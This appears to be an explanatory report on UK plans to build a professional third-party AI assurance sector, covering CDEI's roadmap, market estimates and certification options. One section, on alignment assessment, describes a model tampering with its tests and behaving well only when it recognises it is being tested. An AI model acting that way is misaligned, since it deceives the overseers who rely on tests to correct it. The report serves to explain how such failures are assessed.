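# UK government plans for a professional third-party AI assurance sector

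## What AI assurance is and who checks the checkers

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. A bank might pay for it before letting a model assess mortgage applications, and a regulator might ask to see the results. Since 2021 the UK government has tried to grow a market of independent firms that sell these checks. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which added a plan to make this work a recognised profession. A consortium of standards bodies, professional bodies and independent experts took up the work in June 2026. A month later Prime Minister Andy Burnham merged DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’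 back to DCMS* (2026) reports.

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an auditor vouches for a company's accounts to people who cannot inspect the books themselves. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit that did much of the early UK work on AI assurance, applied the accountants' framework to AI. According to CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), an assurance engagement needs five elements: three parties (the one responsible for the system, the practitioner who checks it, and the user who relies on the check), a subject that the practitioner can measure consistently, criteria to measure it against, enough good evidence, and a conclusion.

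A worked case in the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) fits this template well. A growing company has built an AI system to sift job applications. An outside auditor agrees the scope of an audit with the company's staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures which applicants it passes. The audit finds that the system favours people who live in a certain area, which matters because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability. The company is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the users are whoever relies on the finding, perhaps the company's managers or a regulator. The criteria are the hard part, because someone has to decide what counts as unfair bias and how much of it to tolerate before anyone can interpret the auditor's measurements. Technical standards exist partly to supply such definitions, and the UK government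 has said that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

CDEI also distinguished trust from trustworthiness. People can trust a system that does not deserve it or refuse to use one that does. Assurance is supposed to align the two, so it needs both sound tests and results that people outside the laboratory can interpret.

### The forms it takes

Practitioners use a range of techniques, often several on the same system. The table gives the main ones.

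| Form | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | What could go wrong, from bias and privacy breaches to reputational damage | Staff at an online education platform list possible harms in workshops, and internal auditors then quantify them |
| Bias audit | Whether a system's inputs or outputs show unfair bias | An auditor tests software that sifts job applications |
| Performance testing | Whether a system meets numerical requirements or benchmarks set in advance | A developer of self-driving vehicles tracks safety indicators |
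| Governance or compliance audit | Whether an organisation follows its own policies, outside rules and the law | A manufacturer reviews its processes before selling abroad |
| Conformity assessment | Whether a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements | A technology company has an independent body certify its products |
| Formal verification | Whether a system satisfies a precise requirement, by mathematical proof | A bank checks an updated mortgage model |

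The categories overlap because conformity assessment is an umbrella term that covers testing, inspection and certification. "Audit" is even looser in everyday use. *AI assurance?* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, distinguishes technical audits of a system's inputs and outputs, compliance audits of whether the development team completed the required steps, inspections by regulators over time, and "sociotechnical" audits of a system's effects on society. A recruitment tool could pass the compliance audit and fail the technical one.

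The techniques also differ in how much they leave to judgement. Formal verification works only where someone can state the requirement exactly, and CDEI noted that it cannot guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. Impact assessments, which try to anticipate a system's wider effects on people or the environment, leave far more to judgement because much is uncertain and the assessor has to rely on expertise. An early government blog post by the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2021), as CDEI was later renamed, made a similar distinction between compliance assurance and risk assurance. Risk assurance is open-ended because the assessor must first work out which risks deserve attention. The unit thought outsiders could help with that but did not regard independence as strictly necessary.

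British businesses know the more procedural AI assurance techniques best. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Of those surveyed, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with compliance audits, but 62% were familiar with bias audits and only 35% with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

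### First, second and third parties

It also matters who does the checking. The usual terms come from the international standard *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), and they distinguish checkers by their interest in what they are checking.

A first-party assessment is carried out by the developer itself, or by an outside consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment is carried out by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that tries out a diagnostic tool before buying it. ISO/IEC also places consumer groups and some regulators in this category because they represent users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. These labels do not depend on who hires the assessor, so a firm can take a fee from the company it examines and still count as a third party, provided that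 the company does not control it.

That last point leaves room for doubt about incentives. Independence also has a drawback, since developers know far more about their own models than any outsider. But the government had a reason to favour outsiders. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, DSIT found that people cared as much about who did the assuring as about how it was done. Participants said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive. The sample is small, but the finding is unsurprising. It does not show that third parties should do every kind of check. DBT's *Conformity assessment and accreditation policy in the UK* (2023) concentrates on third-party work but expressly states that this does not imply a general preference for it.

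### Certificates, accreditation and registers

Customers need a way to tell good independent checkers from bad ones. The possible marks of quality have confusingly similar names, and much of the argument over UK policy is about which to build.

Professional certification applies to a person, who studies a defined subject, meets the requirements of a scheme and receives a certificate. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, for example, offers one in AI governance. But a buyer may not know what a given certificate is worth. The UK government reported in the roadmap that DSIT had found the quality of existing certifications for competence in AI assurance hard to establish, and that none came from an organisation with UK accreditation.

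Professional registration also concerns a person. An authority assesses the applicant's existing skills, knowledge and experience against the standards of the profession, and then enters the applicant on a register. Teaching, dentistry and law work this way. Unlike a course certificate, registration carries continuing obligations. A dentist who breaks the profession's rules can lose their place on the register and, with it, the right to practise.

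Certification can also apply to the way an organisation works. A management system standard sets out how an organisation should assign responsibilities, identify risks, and review and correct mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI, and a company that meets it can obtain a certificate from an independent certification body. Process certification is narrower and covers a single procedure, such as the method an assurance firm uses for bias audits or performance tests. Neither certifies the AI product itself, and the UK government put certification of AI products outside the scope of its 2025 plan.

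Accreditation is a formal finding that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to certify, test or inspect. In the UK, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) makes this finding. UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* calls certification bodies "the checkers" and says that UKAS's role is to "check the checkers". UKAS accredits a certification body, which audits a company. If the company passes, it holds "accredited certification" but is not itself accredited, a distinction that much marketing material blurs.

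Accreditation also covers only specific activities. UKAS gives the example of a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens. That accreditation does not necessarily extend to other samples, or even to other antigens in saliva. By the same logic, a body accredited to certify AI management systems has shown that it is competent to do that, but not that it can test a model.

Certification bodies may operate without accreditation, and many do. According to UKAS's *Accreditation*, an unaccredited body may be competent but will struggle to prove it in a way that others accept. Other countries' accreditation bodies regularly review UKAS itself, and the government must monitor it by law.

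### The British institutions

UKAS is a not-for-profit organisation, appointed by the government but operating independently of it. Its latest policy statement (UKAS, 2026) describes it as the only organisation the government recognises for accrediting bodies of this kind in the UK. BSI, the British Standards Institution, is the national standards body. It convenes experts to agree standards and represents the UK in the international organisations that write them. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) maintains the reference standards that make measurements comparable between laboratories. All three organisations long predate any interest in AI, and officials refer to them together as the national quality infrastructure.

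BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is a professional body for people who work in computing. It leads the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which DSIT convened in June 2026 to lay the groundwork for the new profession. UKAS, BSI and NPL are also members of the consortium.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a state body whose researchers directly test the most advanced AI models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as minister for AI, Narayan (2026) said it had over a hundred technical staff. AISI does not appear on BCS's list of the consortium's founding members.

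### Two questions about trust

AISI studies frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. GPT-4, the UK government's standard example of an AI model in its 2024 guide, was near the frontier then and is far behind it now. A model is distinct from the system around it. In the guide's example, ChatGPT was the product that people used, and GPT-4 was the model inside it.

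Unlike most software, frontier models acquire their goals through training, in which developers reward some outputs and discourage others. This can instil goals that the developers did not intend. For example, a model that is rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend. An alignment assessment investigates whether a given model is aligned, including when it may believe that nobody is watching, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test.

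Assurance can therefore address two different questions. The first is whether an organisation manages its AI responsibly. An auditor can largely answer this through documents and interviews, by checking whether a named person is responsible for the system, whether staff can raise concerns, and whether anyone acts on them. The second is whether a model has goals its developers did not intend. Paperwork cannot answer this because the developers may not know themselves, so someone has to experiment on the model.

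The two answers can differ in either direction. A fully certified company with careful managers could deploy a model with a hidden flaw in its goals if no test the company knew how to run revealed it. A disorganised company could, by luck, have a model that does exactly what its makers want. Good management still helps, since a well-run company is more likely to look for problems and act on them. But it is indirect evidence about the model, and fairly weak evidence where the methods for finding problems are immature.

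The line also doesn't fall neatly between paperwork and technical testing. Performance tests and bias audits examine a model's behaviour, and an alignment assessor would want such results. But they compare behaviour with a requirement fixed in advance, and a model can meet that requirement for the wrong reasons. Under ISO/IEC's definition of an audit, the requirements come first, and the auditor then gathers evidence on whether the subject meets them. Nobody has yet agreed on requirements for a model's goals that an auditor could apply in this way. An alignment assessment looks more like the open-ended risk work that government officials described in 2021, in which deciding what to look for is a large part of the job.

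The science is unsettled too. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A profession can still write a code of ethics and a syllabus, but it is much harder to promise that its members can tell an aligned model from one that only looks aligned.

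In principle, the UK's idea of assurance covers both questions. BCS defines the practice as assessing whether an AI system is "safe, trustworthy and working as intended", and a model with goals its developers never intended fails that description. The test of the UK plans is whether their accreditation, funding and professional standards equip anyone to answer the second question as well as the first.

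## 2021 to 2024: the first roadmap, two separate institutions and a count of the market

The UK's policy on AI assurance began with a worry that businesses would be slow to adopt AI. In a CDEI survey, more than a fifth of the organisations that had not yet introduced AI but planned to named uncertainty about regulation and legal responsibility as a barrier. CDEI, then a body of the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (Civil Service World, *DCMS body flags need for artificial-intelligence work to be audited*, 2021), published its roadmap in December 2021. It argued that companies would not invest in systems they could not trust, that customers would not share data with them, and that a market of independent checkers could supply the evidence needed for that trust.

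CDEI wanted a "thriving and effective" market within five years, by December 2026. Its model was the UK's cyber security industry, which in 2019 had 43,000 full-time workers and was worth almost £4 billion to the economy. CDEI also hoped to repeat the success of British standards for quality management and information security, which grew into the international standards ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. It thought British methods for checking AI could be adopted abroad in the same way.

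### What CDEI thought was missing

CDEI judged that the UK had what it needed to build an AI assurance sector but that existing efforts were fragmented. It picked out six areas for work: demand, the supply of services, standards, the profession, regulation and independent research.

Demand for assurance was limited and came mostly from organisations worried about their reputations. The few services on sale mostly met the needs of developers. Standards bodies had many AI projects under way, but often not the kinds most needed for assurance. CDEI gave priority to management system standards and measurement standards, the second of which would let two auditors measure the same risk in the same way. Some regulators had begun work on assurance. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was developing a framework for auditing AI. CDEI wanted other regulators to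 turn their concerns into requirements that an outsider could check. It also wanted companies to let independent researchers examine their systems, as software companies do when they pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws.

Other industries offered two models for vouching for assurance providers, accreditation (a term CDEI used loosely, to cover individual practitioners as well as firms) and chartered professions. CDEI wrote that it was "too early to tell" which model suited AI, and promised to convene a forum and explore pilots with UKAS, BCS and ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. UKAS and BCS belong to the consortium that took up much the same question in June 2026, four and a half years later.

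### The white paper and the guide

The roadmap created no obligations. Chris Philp, the minister who introduced it, said a forthcoming white paper on AI regulation would present assurance as a market-based way to manage risk and a complement to regulation.

The government published that white paper in March 2023. It proposed that existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, apply five broad principles in their own fields, initially without new legal duties. The principles covered safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Assurance was one of the tools that would help companies show they met them. In a procurement notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, officials wrote that assurance would play "a critical role" in supporting the framework.

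Financial auditing, the model for the AI assurance market, has guaranteed demand because company law obliges most large companies to have their accounts audited. The white paper gave no company a comparable duty to buy AI assurance, so demand would have to come from managers who thought it worth the money. CDEI had already found that few managers did.

Officials therefore turned to education. In February 2024 the government published the introductory guide to AI assurance that contains the recruitment example described earlier. By then CDEI had become the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of DSIT. The guide explains the main techniques and technical standards to companies that have never bought assurance. DSIT also maintained an online portfolio of techniques and sponsored the AI Standards Hub, which offers training modules. In March 2024 it issued guidance for companies that use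 AI in recruitment. Buyers could learn from these materials what to ask for, but they still had no reliable way to tell a good provider from a bad one.

### A separate institute for frontier models

In November 2023, the month of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government founded a separate body, AISI, for the most capable models. Like the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, AISI sat within DSIT, but it hired researchers to test models itself instead of trying to get private firms to sell checks to other private firms.

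The UK government later said that AISI deals with the security risks of advanced AI and with the evaluations that developers carry out, while assurance policy covers the whole value chain, from the company that trains a model to the shop or hospital that uses a product built on it.

There were sensible reasons to keep the two institutions separate. Only a handful of organisations build frontier models, so the state could plausibly test those models itself, but it could not do the same for the thousands of organisations that use AI. A government team could also start work at once, while a private market for frontier testing barely existed. The drawback for assurance policy was that government gained the practical experience of testing frontier models, while policy for private assurance firms developed around the needs of ordinary businesses, such as banks and recruiters.

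Plans made in 2024 continued this approach. In the King's Speech that July, the new Labour government said it would place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems, and DSIT expected these to strengthen AISI's role. In November DSIT promised that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and AISI would work together on new assurance techniques, with extra money for AISI's Systemic Safety Grant programme. It did not propose that private assurance firms test frontier models alongside AISI.

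### Counting the market

In November 2023, the month it founded AISI, the government hired the consultancy Frontier Economics under its AI Assurance Programme. Contracts Finder lists the contract at £159,725, running from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. The notice does not name the project, but the contractor and dates fit the market study that DSIT published in November 2024 in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. A report from Imperial College London dates Frontier's assessment to May 2024 and credits it to Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz.

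Frontier's economic analysis was one of four strands. The consultancy DG Cities ran the survey of business leaders and interviewed 30 senior figures from the self-driving vehicle, financial services and recruitment industries. The fourth strand was the focus groups with the public.

DSIT reported an estimated 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA). GVA is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of the goods and services they buy in, so it is smaller than turnover. Some later accounts confuse the two, including ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), which gives the £1 billion as revenues. DSIT also said that the UK market was larger relative to its economy than those of the US, Germany and France.

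Although the market had grown, its problems were much the same as those in CDEI's roadmap three years earlier. The study found that most buyers still wanted assurance mainly to protect their reputations. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. The UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance, and nobody was systematically checking whether the services on sale worked. DSIT cited a review by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used metrics that could cause harm.

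Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* describes the problems in economic terms as four barriers: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. Information asymmetry means that buyers cannot judge quality and assurers cannot see inside the systems they assess. A positive externality arises when a purchase also benefits people who do not pay for it. If an employer pays for a bias audit, for example, much of the benefit goes to job applicants, so employers will tend to buy fewer audits than would be good for society.

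### Why there are two counts of firms

The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two different totals for the number of firms. The minister's foreword refers to "over 524 companies operating in the market", while the introduction, citing the same 2024 research, gives 161 UK-based assurance firms.

The most likely explanation is that the figure of 524 suppliers includes foreign firms that sell in the UK, while 161 covers only firms based there. The wording of both documents fits this explanation, but the roadmap does not reconcile the two figures, and 161 does not appear in the main text of the 2024 study. If this explanation is right, about 363 of the suppliers are British operations of foreign companies.

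Both totals include companies that are not independent checkers. DSIT divided the 524 into 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, 84 specialists and 33 companies that use AI and do their assurance in-house. The 84 specialists, all UK-based, are the closest to the third-party firms that the 2025 roadmap is meant to help, though they too may sell advice or software instead of independent assessments.

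Employment is even more concentrated, with specialists and developers accounting for 96% of the workforce. The other 215 firms, two-fifths of the total, employ about 500 people, or just over two each. DSIT also attributed £0.36 billion of GVA to the specialists. If their staff are about as productive as the market average of £80,000 per worker, the specialists employ roughly 4,500 people. That leaves about 7,600, or 60% of all jobs, at companies that develop AI. Some of those people may assess other companies' systems, but it seems unlikely that most do.

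### How far to trust the numbers

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the whole AI sector's 2023 GVA at £5.8 billion and its workforce at 64,539. If every assurance worker belonged to that sector, the assurance estimates would amount to 17% of its GVA and nearly one in five of its jobs. Against the sector's much larger 2024 figures, the shares fall to 9% of GVA and 15% of jobs. The comparison is rough because the two studies do not cover exactly the same firms, but shares of that size are plausible only if assurance is defined broadly enough to include consultancy, training and much of developers' work on their own products.

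International figures also suggest that the UK count was broad. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on how AI assessment lags in poorer countries, notes that estimates of this market vary widely with definitions. It cites a study that valued the global market at $1.63 billion in 2023. The UK's £1.01 billion is about $1.3 billion, which would be around four-fifths of the world market if both figures measured the same thing. The paper also cites a 2022 survey of the algorithmic auditing field in which only 37% of self-identified practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. That survey was not specific to the UK, but it is a reason not to assume that all 12,572 jobs in the UK count are held by auditors.

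The evidence of growth is also shaky. DSIT reported that the number of specialist firms had risen from 17 to 84 in two years. The figure of 17 comes from an earlier UK government study of the AI sector, carried out by different consultants led by Perspective Economics. They profiled 3,170 AI companies of every kind, whereas Frontier searched specifically for assurance firms, a method that will find more of them. The number of specialists probably did rise, given how much interest in AI grew after 2022, but much of the fivefold increase may be due to the change in method.

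The study's estimate of unmet demand is even less precise. DSIT put the gap between current turnover and what customers might spend at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion.

The study is decent evidence that several dozen British firms specialise in AI assurance and that many more do some of it. The £1.01 billion figure is best read as a rough value for a broad set of activities, of which independent checking is a small part. The UK government acknowledges in its 2025 roadmap that third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market.

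### Two forecasts for 2035

The 2024 study forecasts £6.53 billion in GVA by 2035, and the government has attached two incompatible conditions to that figure. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote in his foreword that the market could pass it "if action is taken". But in the body of the study, DSIT explains that the market would reach £6.53 billion if it kept growing as it did over the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remained. Frontier Economics describes the forecast in the same way as DSIT.

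If the market would reach £6.53 billion with the barriers still in place, ministers cannot present that figure as the reward for removing them. The trade association techUK (2024) nevertheless told its members that the market could grow sixfold "if market barriers are addressed".

A higher forecast appeared in September 2025, in the foreword to the roadmap. Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT, wrote that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country addressed barriers to widespread AI adoption. This is nearly three times the earlier forecast for the same year and in the same unit. The condition concerns how much AI the economy uses and has little to do with the quality of assurance. This makes some sense because DSIT regards assurance as a derivative product whose sales follow the use of AI. But the roadmap does not show how the figure was calculated, so readers cannot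 tell how much extra adoption it assumes or how much assurance each new user would buy.

A year earlier, in 2024, the think tank the Social Market Foundation had published a paper with a similar figure. In it, analysts from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued that AI assurance could be worth over £18 billion a year to the UK by 2030. It is unclear whether this influenced the government's figure, and the target dates are five years apart. The table compares the three projections and the annual growth each would require from a base of £1.01 billion in 2024.

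| Projection for the UK | Source | Condition | Growth required per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion by 2035 | Frontier Economics | Growth continues at the rate of the previous five years, with many barriers still in place | About 18% |
| £18.8 billion by 2035 | UK government | The country addresses barriers to widespread AI adoption | About 30% |
| Over £18 billion a year by 2030 | Social Market Foundation | The UK fosters a thriving group of firms working on AI safety, security and reliability | About 60% |

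None of these forecasts deserves much weight. Frontier's is the most transparent, but it extrapolates five years of growth in a very young market over more than a decade. It could easily be too low, because the UK government's sector study found that the GVA of the whole AI industry doubled in 2024, and assurance might grow similarly fast. It could also be too high if companies keep treating assurance as optional, or if developers do most of the checking themselves.

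### AI Management Essentials

DSIT announced four actions alongside the study: an online platform for assurance resources, a roadmap for third-party assurance, the joint work with AISI, and a tool to translate between the terms that different countries use. Frontier had also suggested incentives for companies to buy assurance, but DSIT offered very little on this. The roadmap was due by the end of 2024 but came out in September 2025.

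The first product planned for the platform was AI Management Essentials (AIME), a free questionnaire that a company would fill in about itself. DSIT based it on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, and meant it to be simple enough for small businesses. The name echoes Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic cyber security. The closest thing to an incentive in the package was DSIT's hope of building AIME into public procurement in the medium term, so that a company bidding for government work might have to show its answers.

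AIME was a first-party assessment of how an organisation manages AI, so a business could complete it honestly without anyone having tested a model. This was reasonable for a small firm that buys its AI from someone else. AIME might also have led some firms to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and hire an outside auditor, because its questions were partly based on that standard.

DSIT began consulting on a draft of AIME in November 2024. In July 2025, Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* still used the government's original description of the tool. It also reported that the government had launched the platform in November 2024, although the study itself said only that DSIT was seeking to develop one. The September 2025 roadmap does not mention AIME, even in connection with procurement. This does not prove that DSIT had abandoned it, because a self-assessment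 tool did not obviously belong in a plan for third-party assurance. It is unclear whether DSIT ever finished the tool.

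## September 2025: three ways to raise quality and the one chosen

DSIT published the roadmap for third-party assurance on 3 September 2025. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), the written statement that announced it to Parliament, describes the roadmap as building on commitments in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote that plan, a broad programme for the British AI industry, at the government's request, and it came out in January.

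The roadmap is only loosely linked to Clifford's recommendation on assurance. Clifford wanted the government to invest in new assurance tools, partly by expanding AISI's grants for safety research, and to build its own tools for testing whether AI systems "perform as claimed and work as intended". HTN's *AI Opportunities Action Plan to establish AI growth zones, unlock data assets* (2025) reports that the government said it would prioritise more money for AISI's programme and look for other ways to grow the domestic AI safety market. The roadmap's £11 million fund for new methods fits the recommendation well, but the plan for a profession does not, because Clifford asked only for better tools. The idea of a profession goes back to the question that CDEI left open in 2021.

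### Four barriers, and one left out

The UK government named four barriers to a trusted third-party market: quality, skills, information access and innovation. Buyers cannot tell how good the services are. Assurance firms struggle to find people with the right mix of knowledge. Companies hold back information that outside assessors need. New testing methods lag behind the models because joint research has little money and few forums.

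The evidence for the skills barrier is fairly good. The government worked with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to find out what AI auditors need to know. Every auditing role required knowledge of risks, regulation, ethics and the client's sector, as well as the ability to judge a system's effects on society. People who audit governance also need leadership and a grasp of strategy, while people who test systems need deep technical knowledge. Assurance firms were training their auditors in-house because outside courses cost too much and had little practical use. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from* quotes a practitioner as saying, "There's no university course for this."

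All four barriers explain why firms struggle to supply good assurance, but not why so few companies buy it. CDEI and Frontier Economics had both treated weak demand as a separate problem, which the September 2025 list omits. Training and credentials are a natural response if the problem is a shortage of good suppliers.

### The evidence on quality

The government's only statistic on quality was the World Privacy Forum's figure that 38% of governance tools had potentially harmful metrics. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed 18 tools in depth and classed seven as problematic. With so small a sample, reclassifying one tool would change the result by almost six percentage points.

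The definition of "problematic" is a bigger weakness than the sample size. Kaye and Dixon looked for three measurement methods that researchers have criticised. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is the four-fifths rule, from the US government's 1978 guidelines on discrimination in hiring. If 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants pass a screening stage, the women's rate is 70% of the men's. This is below the rule's 80% threshold, so it counts as evidence of adverse impact. Programmers have since built that threshold into general fairness software, which people use in other countries and for decisions unrelated to jobs.

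To be counted among the seven, a tool only had to mention one of these methods. The US Government Accountability Office's framework for federal agencies qualified because it names a fairness package as an example of guidance to consider. The OECD's entire online catalogue counted as a single tool. All seven came from governments or international bodies, in Chile, India, Singapore, the US and elsewhere. The only British tool in the sample, a data protection toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, was not one of them. DSIT distinguished between mentioning a metric and using one in its 2024 study, but in the roadmap it wrote only of tools that "may utilise" such metrics, and cited the figure as evidence about "assurance tools on the market".

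So the 38% figure is almost no guide to the services that British firms sell. But the underlying worry has some basis in Britain. Kaye and Dixon note that the UK government's online portfolio of assurance techniques includes an Nvidia method that uses SHAP to explain credit decisions.

Alongside the statistic, the government said that the quality of assurance services is "currently unclear". This more modest claim is much easier to defend, and it seems to have stayed true. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) describes a May 2026 report in which the institute still found limited evidence that current assurance approaches work, and heavy reliance on organisations' self-assessments.

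### Three places to put a mark of quality

The UK government considered quality marks for individual auditors, for audit methods, and for the firms that employ auditors. The company in the earlier example, which hired an outside auditor to check its recruitment software for bias, could look for any of these as a sign that the audit was worth paying for.

One option was to certify or register individuals. The government's model for this was the UK Cyber Security Council, which exists to address the cyber security profession's lack of common standards, low public profile and lack of diversity. The Council has a single standard of competence and commitment for the whole workforce, and a set of specialisms in which people can develop further. Employers can use the standard to see what to expect of a good professional and the specialisms to find the particular expert they need. This structure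 would suit AI assurance, where experts in data protection law and red teamers might belong to the same profession but would need different exams.

The government expected credentials to help assurance firms win business and to assure newcomers that a qualification is worth getting. The main drawback is that a credential needs courses, examiners and continuing training, most of which do not exist for AI assurance. Data science, cyber security and privacy also have their own certificates, so someone would have to decide how much of each an AI auditor can reuse.

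The government's example of **process certification** was a BSI service that tests clients' algorithms, models and datasets, and relies on the international document ISO/IEC 24027 to measure bias consistently. The service shows what this option might look like, but the government described certification against ISO/IEC 24027 as something to develop in future. ISO issued the document as a technical report, which informs readers but does not set requirements, so somebody would first have to write the requirements.

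Firms that use the same certified process should produce comparable results, and a process that follows an international standard should be easier to sell abroad. But the government cited problems with Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of information technology. Certification under that scheme took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey, and the cost deterred many firms from seeking it.

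That comparison may overstate the burden. Common Criteria certificates mostly cover individual products, so a vendor must repeat the process for each new one. An assurance firm could have its bias audit method certified once and then use it for every client. The government's other objections are stronger. Assurance firms often combine several procedures to suit a client, and a certificate for one part is little evidence of the quality of the whole. Best practice is still changing, so a certificate could keep a firm using an outdated method. It could also give the false impression that experts agree on how to audit AI.

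**Accredit the firm.** UKAS would assess the assurance firm. Buyers could look for accredited bodies in UKAS's online directory, CertCheck, and foreign customers would have reason to accept the result because accreditation rests on international standards. But UKAS needs a standard to assess against, and few exist for AI assurance. The services also vary so much that the government doubted anyone could write general requirements for the firms that provide them. It thought the most feasible near-term version was to certify assurance firms' management systems. The recruitment company could then learn that its auditor is well run, but not whether the auditor's bias audits are sound.

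### Why people came first

The government concluded that professionalisation had the most potential in the near term, and that the market was not mature enough for process certification or accreditation. In *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, a note from the law firm Burges Salmon, Whittaker treats both as longer-term goals.

Immaturity is an odd reason for this ranking because it counts against all three options. If experts cannot agree on how to perform a bias audit, they will also find it hard to agree on what a bias auditor should know. Professionalisation differs from the other two options because the government could start without waiting for international committees to finish their standards. A group of British organisations can write a code of ethics in a year, and can list the skills that assurance jobs require. The government said it was prioritising areas where its own levers would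 have most effect, which fits this explanation.

The UK government held back from the strongest option, a regulated profession like dentistry or law, because it thought setting up a regulated body and a professional standard for AI assurance straight away "may be premature". This was sensible, because a statutory register has to fix its entry requirements, and the wrong ones will shut out good practitioners and protect mediocre ones who qualified early. The government wanted a consortium to spend its first year on "building blocks": a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need from clients. Certification or registration would come later.

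The government suggested that certification could begin with auditing, as one specialism within the wider profession, because auditing is especially important for independent checks and is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. The government did not mention another advantage, which is that a competent auditor is easier to describe than a competent investigator of unknown risks, because an audit starts from stated criteria. The drawback is that certification for more open-ended work would have to wait.

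The exercise did not cover certification of AI products, though the government said its approach would complement a product certification scheme if one were introduced. However well the profession develops, the policy will not give hospitals or shoppers a mark showing that an AI product has passed an assessment. But *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) cites a UK poll in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market.

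### Certifying people before the standards exist

*Going pro?* is also the best available test of the government's reasoning. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US research and advocacy group, published it two months before the roadmap. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train assurance professionals. The sample is small, and many interviewees had a commercial interest in the answer, as the researchers acknowledge. Nearly all of them wanted some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about almost everything it should include.

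Interviewees broadly agreed that assurance requires technical skill, legal knowledge and experience of risk management. But their accounts of what assurers do varied so much that no coherent set of activities emerged. They also disagreed about the word "audit". People from financial services wanted to reserve it for a formal exercise with defined standards and consequences, while others used it as a convenient label when talking to clients. One interviewee with a stake in certification said the field first had to agree on the capabilities people need to act responsibly in it.

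This is a serious problem for a general certificate but a smaller one for some specialisms. Auditing methods are reasonably well established for older, predictive systems, such as software that scores job applicants, and an examiner could test whether a candidate knows them. Methods for auditing generative AI have fallen behind the technology. One practitioner thought that the methods for evaluating AI agents, which act with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. A certificate in one would therefore be weak evidence of competence in the other.

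Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks, for example in technical testing, risk management and law, so that a certificate shows what its holder can do. They also mention toxicology, where professionals recertify every five years. AI assurance would need a much shorter interval for anything tied to current models.

The interviewees doubted that any one person would have deep expertise in all three areas, and they preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. If they are right, the recruitment company needs to know whether a firm's team as a whole has the necessary skills and whether its members can work together. A register of individuals can show that a firm employs a qualified statistician and a qualified lawyer, but not that the lawyer understood the statistician's results. Accreditation of firms is better suited to checking this, and it is one of the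 options that the government postponed.

Still, two arguments favour starting with people. First, some of what makes a good assurer does not depend on AI standards. A profession can forbid auditors from the start to hide conflicts of interest or sign off reports without looking at the evidence. Second, where standards are missing, clients depend more on the judgement of the person they hire, so it helps to know something about that person.

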